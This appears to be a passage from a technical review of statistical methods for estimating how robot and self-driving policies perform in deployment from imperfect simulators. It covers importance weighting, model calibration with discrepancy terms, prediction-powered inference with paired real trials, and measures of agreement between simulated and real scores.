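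The next task was cartpole, in which a moving cart balances a pole. Gravity was 10 m/s² in the surrogate and ranged from 7.5 to 15 m/s² in deployment. The corrected values were close to the true ones but became less accurate as the difference in gravity grew. A dynamics model learned from the same real data tended to be less accurate. In the third task, reacher, a two-link arm moves to a target. The links were 0.1 metres long in the surrogate and half or twice that length in deployment. The corrected values were accurate here too, even where the surrogate's uncorrected estimate was far off.

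The theorem does not cover these last two results. The standard versions of cartpole and reacher are deterministic, and Hemo and colleagues point out that the ratio between two deterministic simulators goes to zero or infinity, as with the two sliding robots. The theorem assumes that all ratios lie between fixed positive limits and that the network can represent them exactly. The good results must therefore depend on how the network smooths its estimates between neighbouring states, which the theorem does not address.

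The only test on real hardware used a Kinova arm with seven joints. A simple controller moved the arm to each of five goals ten times, with an average reward of −0.911. The simulator's estimate was −1.181 and the corrected estimate was −1.095, so the correction reduced the error from about 30 to 20 per cent. This is weak evidence for the method, since the improvement of 0.086 is smaller than the corrected estimate's reported standard deviation of 0.101, and the test covered only one controller.

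### Visit frequencies instead of products

Multiplying ratios across steps makes the estimate noisy even if every ratio is exact. Suppose the robot loses one point each time it falls in the corridor, then gets up and continues. At every step, it falls in 3 per cent of real runs and 1 per cent of simulated ones, whatever happened earlier. If each run is weighted by the product of its ratios, the mean squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 with each step, so the effective sample size is 67 per cent of the runs after 10 steps and 2 per cent after 100. Because earlier steps don't affect the chance of a fall, a tester could avoid the product and count each simulated fall three times.

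*Marginalised importance sampling* extends this idea to other environments. The weight of a simulated step depends only on how often the policy visits that state and takes that action in each environment:

w(s,a) = d_dep(s,a) / d_sur(s,a)

where d stands for the visit frequency. The tester multiplies the reward of each simulated step by this one weight. In the original corridor nothing changes, because there is only one way to be standing after ten steps, and the ratio of visit frequencies, 0.737/0.904, is again 0.815. The gain comes when many different histories lead to the same state.

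The method originated in off-policy evaluation. Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, explain that the logarithm of a product of weights is a sum of many terms, so in a simple case the product is approximately lognormal and its variance grows exponentially with the number of steps. Their estimator instead estimates the state frequencies at each step from those at the previous step, and the bound on its mean squared error grows only with the cube of the number of steps.

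This improvement requires the recorded state to contain everything that affects the future. If a worn wheel makes later falls more likely but the log records only position, two robots at the same position can have different chances of falling, and giving them the same weight would be wrong. The modeller could include the whole history in the state, but Xie and colleagues cite a proof that no estimator can then avoid exponential growth in general.

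Visit frequencies are also harder to estimate than transition ratios, because nobody has yet run the policy in deployment. Katdare, Jiang and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Marginalized Importance Sampling for Off-Environment Policy Evaluation*, use the simulator as an intermediate step. If μ is the frequency of a state and action in the real log, then

d_dep / μ = (d_sur / μ) × (d_dep / d_sur)

The tester has samples for both parts of the first factor and can learn it with the same convex method as before. The tester has to learn the second factor indirectly, but that factor should be close to one if the simulator is good.

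The indirect method uses a balance condition, which requires that a policy be in a state as often as its runs start there or arrive there from another state. The real log shows where actions lead in deployment, and the first factor adjusts the log to the states that the policy visits in the simulator. The algorithm then chooses the second factor to minimize the largest violation of the balance condition over a class of test functions.

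The method assumes that the two environments have the same states, actions and starting conditions. The log has to cover everything the policy does in the simulator, and the simulator has to cover everything the policy does in deployment, which is the overlap condition again. The network must be able to represent the first factor, and the test functions must be varied enough to reproduce the policy's true value function, which is unknown. The paper gives a convergence rate of 1/√n, but one term in its bound is the square root of a quantity that shrinks as 1/√n, so the bound guarantees only the slower rate of n^(−1/4).

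The method is called β-DICE. The table compares its mean squared error with that of the uncorrected simulator and, in the third column, the best of three earlier methods that estimate visit frequencies from the real log alone.

| Task | Uncorrected simulator | Best method without a simulator | β-DICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (a small grid world) | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.025 |
| Cartpole | 0.0026 | 0.0014 | 0.00006 |
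| Reacher | 0.081 | 0.0007 | 0.00008 |
| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | 15 | 0.0011 | 0.0004 |
| Real Kinova arm | 0.00011 | 0.00032 | 0.00004 |

The improvement was large in most simulated tasks. On the real arm, the uncorrected simulator was already more accurate than the methods that used no simulator, and β-DICE reduced its typical error by about 40 per cent. In simulation, accuracy fell markedly once the gap between the environments exceeded 60 per cent. It also fell as the tested policy became less similar to the one that had collected the log, and the reported estimates varied widely from one attempt to the next.

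### Later methods

Hemo and colleagues avoid the transition ratio. They fit a function that predicts a policy's future reward from a state and an action, and use the simulator only to make this fit more precise. For each recorded real step, they reset the simulator to the same state, take the same action and compute what the prediction error would be if the simulator were right. They subtract λ times this simulated error from the error on the real step, where λ is a constant. They then add back λ times the average simulated error over many more simulated steps, weighted by visit frequencies.

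The subtracted and added terms have the same expected value however wrong the simulator's dynamics are, so the simulator's bias cancels. This technique, called a *control variate*, reduces variance more when the simulated errors follow the real ones more closely. The cancellation depends on correct visit-frequency weights. When these are unknown, a classifier has to estimate them, which can reintroduce some bias.

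In a test with a simulated humanoid robot, the surrogate's gravity had the wrong strength and direction. The control-variate method was more accurate than real data alone for every size of log. Simply mixing real and simulated data gave the lowest error with the smallest log, but the control-variate method had lower error than mixing beyond about 2,000 samples. The method requires a simulator that can start from any recorded state, so it can't be used when the log does not contain the full state.

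*Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* (2026) applies transition ratios to runs from a simulator whose dynamics the tester cannot change. Its algorithm searches for alternative dynamics that would make an evaluation imprecise, with a penalty that keeps them close to the simulator's own. *RoboFQE* (2026) instead uses no simulator and learns the value of a camera-guided robot policy from recorded real trajectories. This avoids estimating ratios, but all the information must come from the recordings.

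### Refitting the simulator's parameters

The traditional use of real data is to correct the simulator itself, which engineers call *system identification* and statisticians call *calibration*. They adjust unknown parameters, such as friction, until the simulator reproduces the recorded behaviour. For the corridor, a long log would give a fall rate of 0.03, and the refitted simulator would give the correct value of 0.737 for any number of runs. This method needs no weights, and the tester can evaluate further policies in the same simulator.

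Refitting the simulator's parameters works if some setting of them makes the simulator correct. Suppose instead that the real robot's motors weaken, so that it falls with probability 0.01 in each of the first five steps and 0.05 in each later one, while the simulator has a single fall rate for all steps. Fitting that rate to a long log of ten-step crossings gives 0.029. The refitted simulator predicts a success rate of 0.747 for ten steps, close to the true 0.736, but for a corridor of twenty steps it predicts 0.56 when the true rate is 0.44. Transition ratios that depend on the robot's position would give exactly 0.736 for ten steps, but the log has no data for estimating the ratios for steps 11 to 20.

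In the lecture slides *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, O'Hagan (2016) gives the example of a machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator assumes that work equals β · x, where β is the machine's efficiency. The true efficiency is 0.65, but friction reduces the real output to 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). With unlimited data, the fitted value of β depends on where the observations lie. It is 0.605 for efforts between 0.1 and 2, 0.565 between 0.1 and 4, and 0.529 between 2 and 6. With 91 observations in the last range, the estimate is 0.528 with a standard deviation of 0.007, so the true value is 17 standard deviations away. More data from this range would make the analyst more confident in a value near 0.529, not bring the estimate closer to 0.65.

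Predictions outside the range of the data can be much worse. In O'Hagan's second example, an object heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools, with its temperature peaking at time 2.24. A simulator fitted to observations up to time 1 predicts the peak at time 5.00 and overestimates the peak temperature by 60 per cent. When fitted to observations up to time 4, it predicts the peak at time 2.52 and the peak temperature to within 3 per cent.

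### Adding a discrepancy term

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, account for errors that no parameter setting can remove. In O'Hagan's notation, their model is

observation = η(x,θ) + δ(x) + noise

where η is the simulator's output under conditions x with parameters θ, and δ is the *discrepancy*, the remaining difference between simulator and reality. The analyst gives δ a Gaussian process as its prior, which is a probability distribution over functions, usually smooth ones. The data then update θ and δ together.

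An additive correction can fix errors that reweighting cannot. In the sliding-robot example, no weight can turn a simulated slide of 68.0 centimetres into the real 65.8, but adding a discrepancy of −2.2 centimetres corrects the prediction exactly. In robotics, a method called *residual dynamics* adds a learned correction to the simulator's prediction at each step. Katdare, Jiang and Driggs-Campbell argue that such corrections are more vulnerable to a wrong choice of model than their own method is.

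A well-known objection is that the same data cannot separate the parameters from the discrepancy. For any θ, the analyst can set δ(x) equal to reality minus η(x,θ) to get a perfect fit. The distance of 65.8 centimetres fits a friction coefficient of 0.30 with a discrepancy of −2.2 centimetres, 0.31 with no discrepancy, or 0.32 with a discrepancy of +2.1 centimetres. Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014) call this confounding and conclude that only meaningful prior information can resolve it. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), the prior for the discrepancy can still influence the estimated parameters however much data the analyst collects.

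One reply is that a prediction needs only the sum of the two terms. All three explanations give the same distance for a push at two metres per second, so a tester can evaluate a policy that always pushes at that speed without knowing the friction. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) proves that, under certain conditions, the predictions converge on the real response even when the estimated parameters are unreasonable. In O'Hagan's machine example, predictions inside the range of the data also improved with more observations.

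This reply does not hold for conditions outside the data. If the new policy pushes at three metres per second and the discrepancy stays the same, the three explanations predict 150.7, 148.0 and 145.4 centimetres. The difference of 5 centimetres per push grows to half a metre after ten pushes. For policy evaluation, the objection therefore matters most when the new policy behaves differently from the one that produced the log. Recording pushes at several speeds would help distinguish the explanations, and *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) lists data from several operating conditions among the remedies.

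Outside knowledge is another remedy. O'Hagan assumed that the machine's discrepancy is zero at zero effort and becomes more negative as effort rises, because friction can only waste work. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency using realistic priors like this. Predictions far outside the data remain difficult because they also require knowing the discrepancy there.

Others have removed the ambiguity by defining which parameter value is correct. In *L₂ calibration*, it is the value that brings the simulator closest to reality on average over a chosen range of conditions. Data can determine this value, but Li and Xiong (2026) note in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* that it need not equal the physical value. For the machine, it would be 0.565 or 0.529, depending on the range.

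Li and Xiong instead try to recover the physical parameter. They divide the discrepancy into a part that remains at the true parameter value, a part proportional to the error in the parameter, and a remainder for more complicated effects. They make the parameter identifiable by choosing in advance what the first part averages over selected conditions, using zero if the analyst has no better value. They report accurate predictions of how mirrors for chip manufacturing behave at temperatures far above those in the data. But the default of zero would be wrong for O'Hagan's machine, whose real output is below the ideal at every level of effort. This method therefore also depends on what the analyst knows about the simulator's errors.

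## Correcting simulated results with paired real trials

Reweighting transitions and adding a discrepancy term both require a model of the simulator's errors. If a tester can run the policy in deployment a few times, measuring the average error directly is simpler. A *paired trial* is one scenario run both in the surrogate and in deployment. For example, the robot carries a certain load over a certain patch of floor in the real corridor, and the developers reproduce that load and floor in the simulator.

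The general method is *prediction-powered inference*. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists who can easily get machine-learning predictions for many cases but have measurements, which are harder to get, for only a few. In policy evaluation, simulated outcomes replace the predictions and real outcomes replace the measurements.

### The rectifier

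Let Y be the real outcome of a scenario and F its simulated outcome. The tester runs n paired trials and simulates N further scenarios. The estimate of the policy's value in deployment is

V̂ = (average of F over the N further scenarios) + (average of Y − F over the n pairs)

The second term, the *rectifier*, estimates the gap between the real and simulated scores, so adding it to the simulated score should give the real one.

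Suppose the robot completes 79 of 100 real crossings and 95 of the 100 matching simulated ones. The rectifier is 0.79 − 0.95 = −0.16. The simulated success rate over a very large number of further scenarios is 0.904, so the estimate is 0.904 − 0.16 = 0.744. This is closer to the true value, 0.737, than the 0.79 from the real trials alone. The simulator improved the estimate because the simulated success rate was higher on the 100 paired scenarios than on the larger set, which showed that the 100 were easier than usual.

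The estimate is unbiased however poor the simulator is, because the simulator's average appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

E[V̂] = E[F] + E[Y] − E[F] = E[Y] = V_dep

If a broken simulator reported a success every time, the first term would be 1, the rectifier would be the real success rate minus 1, and the estimate would equal the real success rate.

The tester can use the rectifier without knowing what is wrong with the simulator. For the robot that sometimes arrives without its parcel, the rectifier corrects the errors in the dynamics and the scoring together. But it will miss the effect of a rare situation that the paired trials don't include. If one real crossing in 1,000 is oily, 100 paired trials will usually include no oily crossings.

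### What limits the precision

The variance of the estimate is

Var(Y − F)/n + Var(F)/N

and a 95 per cent confidence interval for large samples extends 1.96 times the square root of this in each direction. More simulation shrinks only the second term. With 100 pairs and 1,000 further simulated crossings, the second term is already small in the corridor, and from then on only more real trials or a simulator that tracks the real outcomes better will make much difference.

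The variance of the difference depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated outcomes:

Var(Y − F) = Var(Y) + Var(F) − 2ρ · sd(Y) · sd(F)

In the corridor, Var(Y) is 0.194 and Var(F) is 0.086, so the variance of the difference is 0.280 − 0.259ρ. If falls were accidents with the same probability in every crossing, ρ would be zero and the simulator would not help. Suppose instead that some crossings are harder than others in both environments, perhaps because the load is heavier, while the overall success rates stay at 0.904 and 0.737. The table shows the variance per real trial with unlimited simulation, and the number of pairs needed to match the precision of 100 real trials without a simulator. The "tuned" columns refer to a refinement explained below.

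| Correlation | Variance, plain correction | Variance, tuned correction | Pairs needed, plain | Pairs needed, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.280 | 0.194 | 145 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.202 | 0.176 | 105 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 0.151 | 0.145 | 78 | 75 |
| 0.545 (the maximum) | 0.139 | 0.136 | 72 | 70 |

Without the simulator, the variance is 0.194 per real trial. The plain correction lowers the variance only if ρ exceeds sd(F)/(2 · sd(Y)), which is about 0.33 in the corridor. At ρ = 0.3 the estimate is still unbiased, but the tester would get a slightly lower variance by ignoring the simulator.

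The correlation has a maximum here because every outcome is a success or a failure. In at least 16.7 per cent of scenarios, the simulated robot must succeed where the real one falls, which keeps ρ at or below 0.545. For outcomes measured on a continuous scale, a large gap between simulated and real results need not reduce precision. In the earlier example without randomness, the second sliding robot always stops 2.2 centimetres short of the first, so the difference has no variance and a single paired trial gives the exact correction.

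### Tuning the size of the correction

The plain correction gives the simulator the same weight whether it is informative or not. Treating the simulated outcomes as a control variate, the technique that Hemo and colleagues apply to single steps, adds an adjustable coefficient λ:

V̂ = (average of Y over the pairs) + λ · (average of F over the further scenarios − average of F over the pairs)

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain correction, and setting λ = 0 ignores the simulator. With unlimited simulation, the best λ is ρ · sd(Y)/sd(F), which reduces the variance per real trial to (1 − ρ²) · Var(Y). In the corridor, a correlation of 0.3 gives a best λ of 0.45 and a variance of 0.176, while a correlation of 0.5 gives a best λ of 0.75 and a variance of 0.145. A negative λ can also be useful. If the simulated outcome were always the opposite of the real one, the plain correction would have four times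 the variance of the real trials alone, but λ = −1 would reduce the variance to zero.

A tester can use these formulas to plan how many real trials to run. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes ρ² as the fraction of the variance in the true outcomes that the predictions explain, and uses such quantities to calculate the number of measurements a study needs. To estimate the robot's success rate to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, the developers would need about 300 real crossings without simulation, or about 225 if each were paired with a simulated crossing and the correlation were 0.5. Halving the number of real trials would require a correlation of 0.71, which is impossible in this corridor.

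The best λ is unknown, so the tester has to estimate it from the same few pairs. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, if outcomes are normally distributed and simulation is unlimited, tuning λ this way gives a more accurate estimate than the real trials alone only when the absolute correlation between simulated and real outcomes exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of pairs. This threshold is 0.35 for 10 pairs, 0.24 for 20 and 0.13 for 60. The formula for success-or-failure outcomes is more complicated, but as a rule of thumb, a correlation of 0.3 is too weak to rely on with only ten pairs.

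Using the same pairs twice also introduces a small bias and makes the result look more precise than it is. The usual variance formula treats the estimated λ as known, so the reported interval is narrower than the one from real data alone even when the true error is larger. Mani and colleagues tested this on protein structure predictions whose correlation with the true labels was 0.81. With 20 labels, the intervals contained the true value only 87 per cent of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone.

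*Cross-fitting* removes the bias. The tester splits the pairs in half, estimates λ on one half and applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. This raises the required correlation to 1/√(n/2 − 2) in the normal case, or 0.35 for 20 pairs. In the protein experiments, reusing all the labels tended to give a smaller error than cross-fitting, whose main benefit was a more reliable interval.

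### SureSim on a robot arm

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* applies prediction-powered inference to robot arms in a method called SureSim. The tester draws a large set of scenarios, simulates all of them, and picks some at random for real trials. The simulated average therefore includes the scenarios that are paired with real trials.

The researchers collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They reproduced the robot, cameras and table in the simulator ManiSkill3. The first policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate from 200 demonstrations, and they tested it on other objects. Its scores included partial credit, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp. The second policy was π₀, a general-purpose robot model that follows written instructions, which they had trained further on seven objects.

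In each paired trial for the tomato policy, the real outcome was an object's average over five starting positions, and the simulated outcome was its average over 100 starts close to those five. The 60 paired trials in each analysis therefore used 300 real runs. The team repeated the analysis with 100 random selections of 60 objects.

| Policy | Correlation | Average real score | Average simulated score | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
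|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.72 | 0.246 | 0.188 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π₀, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.983 | 0.932 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

With 700 additional simulated objects, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the tomato policy had an average width of 0.16, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. This saves a useful number of real trials, but the interval is still wide for a policy with an average score of about 0.25.

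The size of the gap between simulated and real scores did not determine whether the simulator helped. The simulated score was too low by 0.058 for the tomato policy and by 0.051 for π₀ with three starting positions, yet using the simulator saved a quarter of the real trials in the first case and none in the second. π₀ almost always succeeded from those three positions, so there was little variation for the simulator to predict, and subtracting its scores doubled the variance.

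The two π₀ experiments used the same policy and simulator and differed only in whether they included a fourth starting position, which was harder in both reality and simulation. Much of the correlation of 0.59 must therefore have come from the difference in difficulty between that position and the others, which the simulator reproduced. A correlation measured on one set of scenarios may be higher or lower than the correlation on another.

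*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has since included a similar combination of simulation and a few paired real trials in a benchmark for fine manipulation, such as inserting a peg into a hole.

### Intervals for small samples

The usual confidence interval relies on the average being approximately normally distributed, which may not be true with 60 trials. SureSim uses a method by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that is valid for any number of trials if every score lies within known limits.

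The method tests each possible value of the mean with an imaginary series of bets. To test whether the mean score is 0.5, a tester might bet so that each success multiplies the stake by 1.25 and each failure multiplies it by 0.75. If the true mean is 0.5, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever grows tenfold is at most 10 per cent. If it grows tenfold, the tester rejects 0.5. For a policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, rejection typically takes about 13 trials. The 90 per cent confidence interval consists of all the values that the tester does not reject.

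The guarantee limits how much the interval narrows. The variance for the tomato policy fell by almost half, which would narrow an ordinary large-sample interval by about 28 per cent, but SureSim's interval narrowed by only 14 per cent. One likely reason is that the difference between two scores can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and the bets have to allow for this wider range.

The SureSim team compared their intervals with control-variate intervals in two tests where the true value was known or nearly known. The first used two simulators with different lighting in place of simulation and reality, with a correlation of 0.97 between them. The second used artificial random numbers with a chosen mean. In both tests, as the number of simulated results grew, the control-variate intervals came to contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level. In the artificial data, this happened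 whenever they became narrower than SureSim's intervals, except at 99 per cent confidence.

The researchers attribute the failure to bias and to a variance estimate that can be too low in small samples. The result is somewhat surprising because these intervals used Chebyshev's inequality, which normally makes them very wide. At 90 per cent confidence, they extend 3.2 standard errors in each direction, about twice as far as intervals based on the normal distribution. Either the estimated standard error must have been far too small or the bias must have been large. The lighting test is also less certain than the other, because only 400 held-out simulated trials determined its "true" mean.

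### When the guarantee applies

SureSim's guarantee assumes that all scenarios, paired and simulated, come from the deployment distribution. Suppose the pairs do, but the further simulated scenarios come from somewhere else. The two simulated averages then no longer cancel, and the plain estimate has a bias of

(expected F in the further scenarios) − (expected F in the paired scenarios)

SureSim's own experiments did not fully meet this condition. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so the team took the additional simulated objects from RoboCASA, a library of more than 2,100 digital models. They removed objects with no counterpart among the real ones, such as plates. The digital models also came from different sources, some from an online repository and others from a text-to-3D program.

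For π₀ with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 on models of the real objects and 0.772 on the library objects. Both figures are averages over the 100 repeated selections, so the difference is not due to one unusual selection. This difference moves SureSim's estimate from 0.825, the average of the real trials, to about 0.78. The shift is a bias if the policy will be deployed on objects like the 120 real ones. If it will instead be deployed on objects like those in the library, the lower estimate is correct provided that the simulator's average error is the same for both collections, which nobody measured. For the tomato policy, the two simulated averages differed by only 0.014.

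The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that these intervals contain the real performance at the stated rate. The SureSim paper states the assumption and shows that the two sets of simulated scores have broadly similar distributions. A tester can satisfy the assumption by making one list of scenarios and choosing at random which of them to run for real.

Inaccurate pairing mostly reduces precision. If the developers accidentally shuffled the simulated crossings, so that each real crossing had the wrong partner, the averages in the formula would not change and the estimate would still be unbiased. But the correlation would be about zero, and a tester who computed the variance of the shuffled differences would get 0.280 per trial. Simulating the paired crossings systematically differently from the others is worse, because it can bias the estimate. For example, if the developers model the floor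 carefully for the paired crossings but assume an average floor for all others, the two simulated averages may differ.

Accurate pairing is difficult even with a good simulator. The SureSim team point out that repeated real trials from the same starting position can end differently, because small changes in lighting or placement affect the policy. The tomato policy also makes random choices. To raise the correlation between real and simulated scores, the team used the same random seed in both environments and averaged the simulated results over 20 starts within a two-centimetre square around each real one. Averaging removes much of the chance variation from the simulated score, but the real score still varies by chance.

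The policy also has to stay the same, because the gap depends on it. Suppose the developers slow the robot down, so that it falls with probability 0.005 per step in the simulator and 0.01 in the real corridor. Its success rates are now 0.951 in the simulator and 0.904 in the corridor, a gap of −0.047. If the developers added the old policy's rectifier of −0.167 to the new simulated score, they would estimate 0.784, which is 0.12 too low. Some simulators err by similar amounts for several policies, but the guarantee does not assume this, and it does not cover a reused rectifier when the errors differ.

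### Control variates for self-driving cars

Paired trials are easier to obtain in driving, because developers can reconstruct a recorded scene in a simulator afterwards. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, used control variates in this way before SureSim. They show that with n pairs and k further simulated scenarios, the best coefficient multiplies the variance of the real-only estimate by

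1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)

Their real-world test used recordings of one driving policy and a neural simulator that rebuilds the recorded scenes and can render them from new camera positions. They had 138 pairs and 781 further simulations for intersections, and 75 pairs and 423 further simulations for curvy roads. They measured the distance to the nearest vehicle and the deviation from the centre of the lane. The correlation was above 0.9 for both measures, and the variance fell by 70 to 83 per cent. At intersections, the tester would need 807 real samples to match the precision that 138 pairs gave for the distance to the nearest vehicle.

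The correlation in that last case was 0.995, so the simulator predicted the real result almost perfectly. With unlimited simulation the formula would allow a reduction of 99 per cent, and most of the remaining uncertainty came from having only 781 further simulations. Distances in a rebuilt scene are probably easier to predict than success or failure in a manipulation task, because the recording already fixes the road and much of the traffic. The result concerns averages, and Luo, Yang and colleagues note that full validation must also measure extreme outcomes and target known failures. They add that real test data often over-represent interesting or dangerous scenarios, which violates their assumption of representative sampling.

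The method worked less well on a four-legged robot, which was scored on how closely it followed a commanded velocity. The correlation between simulated and real results over 200 pairs was only 0.07, so the control variate reduced the variance by less than half a per cent. The team then used 50 of the pairs to train a *metric correlator function*, which predicts the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by just 6 per cent because only 150 pairs remained for the estimate itself.

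Using 40 pairs for training instead gave almost the same reduction. Luo, Yang and colleagues equate this with running 38 per cent more real tests, but variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so about 6 per cent more would have had the same effect. The 38 per cent figure appears to leave out the pairs the team used for training.

### X4Val and learned predictions

The predictions can also come from a neural network instead of a simulation of the same scenario. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains one to predict the outcome from information about the scenario. For the corridor, it might predict the chance of a successful crossing from a photograph of the floor. The training data can include simulations, results of older policies, or trials in other places, none of which need to match the deployment distribution.

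The estimate then needs two sets of data from deployment. One is a set of m scenarios without outcomes, such as photographs of the corridor on ordinary days. The other is a set of n real trials of the current policy. With f for the network's prediction,

V̂ = (average of f over the m scenarios) + (average of Y − f over the n real trials)

This is the plain correction with f in place of F, so prediction errors cancel in the same way. They cancel only if both sets come from the deployment distribution and the network was not trained on the outcomes used to correct its predictions. X4Val therefore divides the real trials into several groups and predicts each group's outcomes with a network trained on the other groups and the auxiliary data. Old results that would make the rectifier misleading can still be useful for training, because the real trials of the current policy correct the network's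 errors.

Luo, Watson and colleagues first considered a hypothetical driving policy that had been tested in the United States and was now moving to Germany. They used the American results as auxiliary data and had 86,848 German scenarios without outcomes. The variance of the estimate was 15 to 20 per cent lower than with the German test results alone, which makes a confidence interval about 8 to 11 per cent narrower.

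In the second case, which covered successive versions of a policy, the team had 1,000 results for each of five earlier versions, 200 for the current one and 257 further scenarios. X4Val reduced the variance by 38.4 per cent, so 62 trials of the current policy would be as informative as 100 without the method. The first case compared planned paths with recorded ones, and the second used a full driving simulation in place of reality, so neither measured performance on the road.

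The second case also shows that the coefficient can matter a lot when there are few additional scenarios. An ordinary control variate with a learned prediction and λ fixed at 1 had 2.8 times the variance of the real-only estimate, because an average over 257 predictions is noisy. With a tuned λ, the variance was 34 per cent lower than without predictions. In the German case, where additional scenarios were plentiful, tuning increased the variance reduction by only about three percentage points. X4Val deals with the added variance by training the network to minimise the variance of the final estimate instead of the average prediction error.

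The third test used a real robot arm that stacked one cube on another. The team had 100 real trials, 200 photographs of other starting arrangements, and 5,000 simulated trials of a different policy trained on the same task in simulation. Exact pairing was impractical because the team did not know the precise positions of the real cubes. A network trained on the simulated trials and then on the real ones consistently reduced the variance. It tended to do better when the team divided the real trials into more groups, because each network then had more of them to train on.

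## Measures of a surrogate's accuracy, and the evidence from robot policies

Paired trials correct the estimate for one policy. Developers who compare many policies also want to know how far they can trust the simulator in general, so they run several policies in it whose real success rates they have already measured, and report how well the simulated and real scores agree. Good agreement can mean that the simulator gives the right success rates, ranks the policies correctly, or reproduces the failures that occur in deployment. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

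### Four measures of agreement

Let s be a policy's real success rate and ŝ its simulated one. The *mean absolute error* is the average of |ŝ − s| over the policies. The *Pearson correlation* is the covariance of ŝ and s divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 whenever the points (s, ŝ) lie on a rising straight line, even one far from the line ŝ = s. The *Spearman correlation* is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it equals 1 whenever the policies have the same order in simulation as in reality.

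The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) also concerns the order, but it takes into account how much each mistake matters. If the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, the violation vᵢⱼ is the difference between their real success rates. If the order is right, vᵢⱼ is zero. MMRV is the average of each policy's largest violation over all K policies:

MMRV = (1/K) · Σᵢ maxⱼ vᵢⱼ

The table applies the four measures to three small examples with three policies each.

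| Simulated scores | Real scores | Mean absolute error | Pearson | Spearman | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.027 | −1 | −1 | 0.033 |
| 0.90, 0.11, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.10, 0.11 | 0.007 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.007 |

In the first row, the simulator ranks the policies correctly and gets the differences between them right, but it overestimates every success rate by 0.40. In the second row, no estimate is off by more than 0.04, but the simulator ranks the policies in exactly the reverse order. MMRV is still low because the policies are almost equally good, so picking the wrong one lowers the success rate by at most 0.04. In the third row, one strong policy is enough to produce a near-perfect Pearson correlation. The simulator swaps the two weak policies, which halves the Spearman correlation but has hardly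 any practical effect.

The decision to release a policy depends on its actual success rate. If the requirement is 0.60, a developer relying on the simulator in the first row would approve three policies that all fall short. The same simulator would be ideal for choosing between policies, where only the order matters. The developer could also subtract 0.40 from its scores and use them for release decisions, but, as with any reused rectifier, this works only if the simulator's error on the next policy is also 0.40.

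A developer looking for faults needs a simulator that reproduces the real failures. None of the four measures tests this, because they use only each policy's overall success rate. Suppose the corridor robot falls in 26 of 100 real crossings and in 26 of the 100 matching simulated ones. The success rates agree exactly, but if the falls are unrelated, only about seven crossings end in a fall in both environments. An engineer who studies the 26 simulated falls would mostly be studying crossings that succeeded in reality, and would miss about 19 of the real falls. The correlation over scenarios, which SureSim relies on, is zero here, although the correlation over policies could still be perfect.

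### World models as policy evaluators

MMRV comes from SIMPLER, a 2024 project that evaluated real-world manipulation policies in simulation. Conventional simulators require someone to model each scene and its objects. Several research groups have since turned to *world models*, learned simulators that predict the next observations from past observations and actions. Most generate video. Given the current camera images and the robot's next movements, they predict the images that the cameras would record. These models are attractive because real trials take a lot of human work. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites 100 hours of it for 2,500 trials of a policy called OpenVLA.

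*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest correlation with real-robot results. It tested a world model, HF-WM, on six general-purpose policies from RoboArena, a leaderboard of real-robot results. All six policies had run in the same 90 sessions. For each session, HF-WM received the first camera images and the actions the policy had taken, and generated a video of the outcome. The language model GPT-5 then judged from the video whether the robot had completed its task.

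The simulated success rates differed from the real ones by 2.41 percentage points on average. The Pearson correlation was 0.983, the Spearman correlation 0.956 and MMRV 0.002. The MMRV is above zero only because HF-WM gave the same score to two policies whose real results differed by one session in 90, or 0.011. Dividing this difference by the six policies gives 0.002.

In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on 30 hours of robot data. The robot had collected the data largely without supervision, sometimes overnight, by following varied instructions with a few objects. They tested the model on 18 policies, which they had trained on demonstrations of differing quantity and quality so that the success rates would vary widely. They ran each policy in 20 real trials and 50 simulated ones, in which the policy responded to images generated by the world model. The correlation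 between the real and simulated success rates was 0.877.

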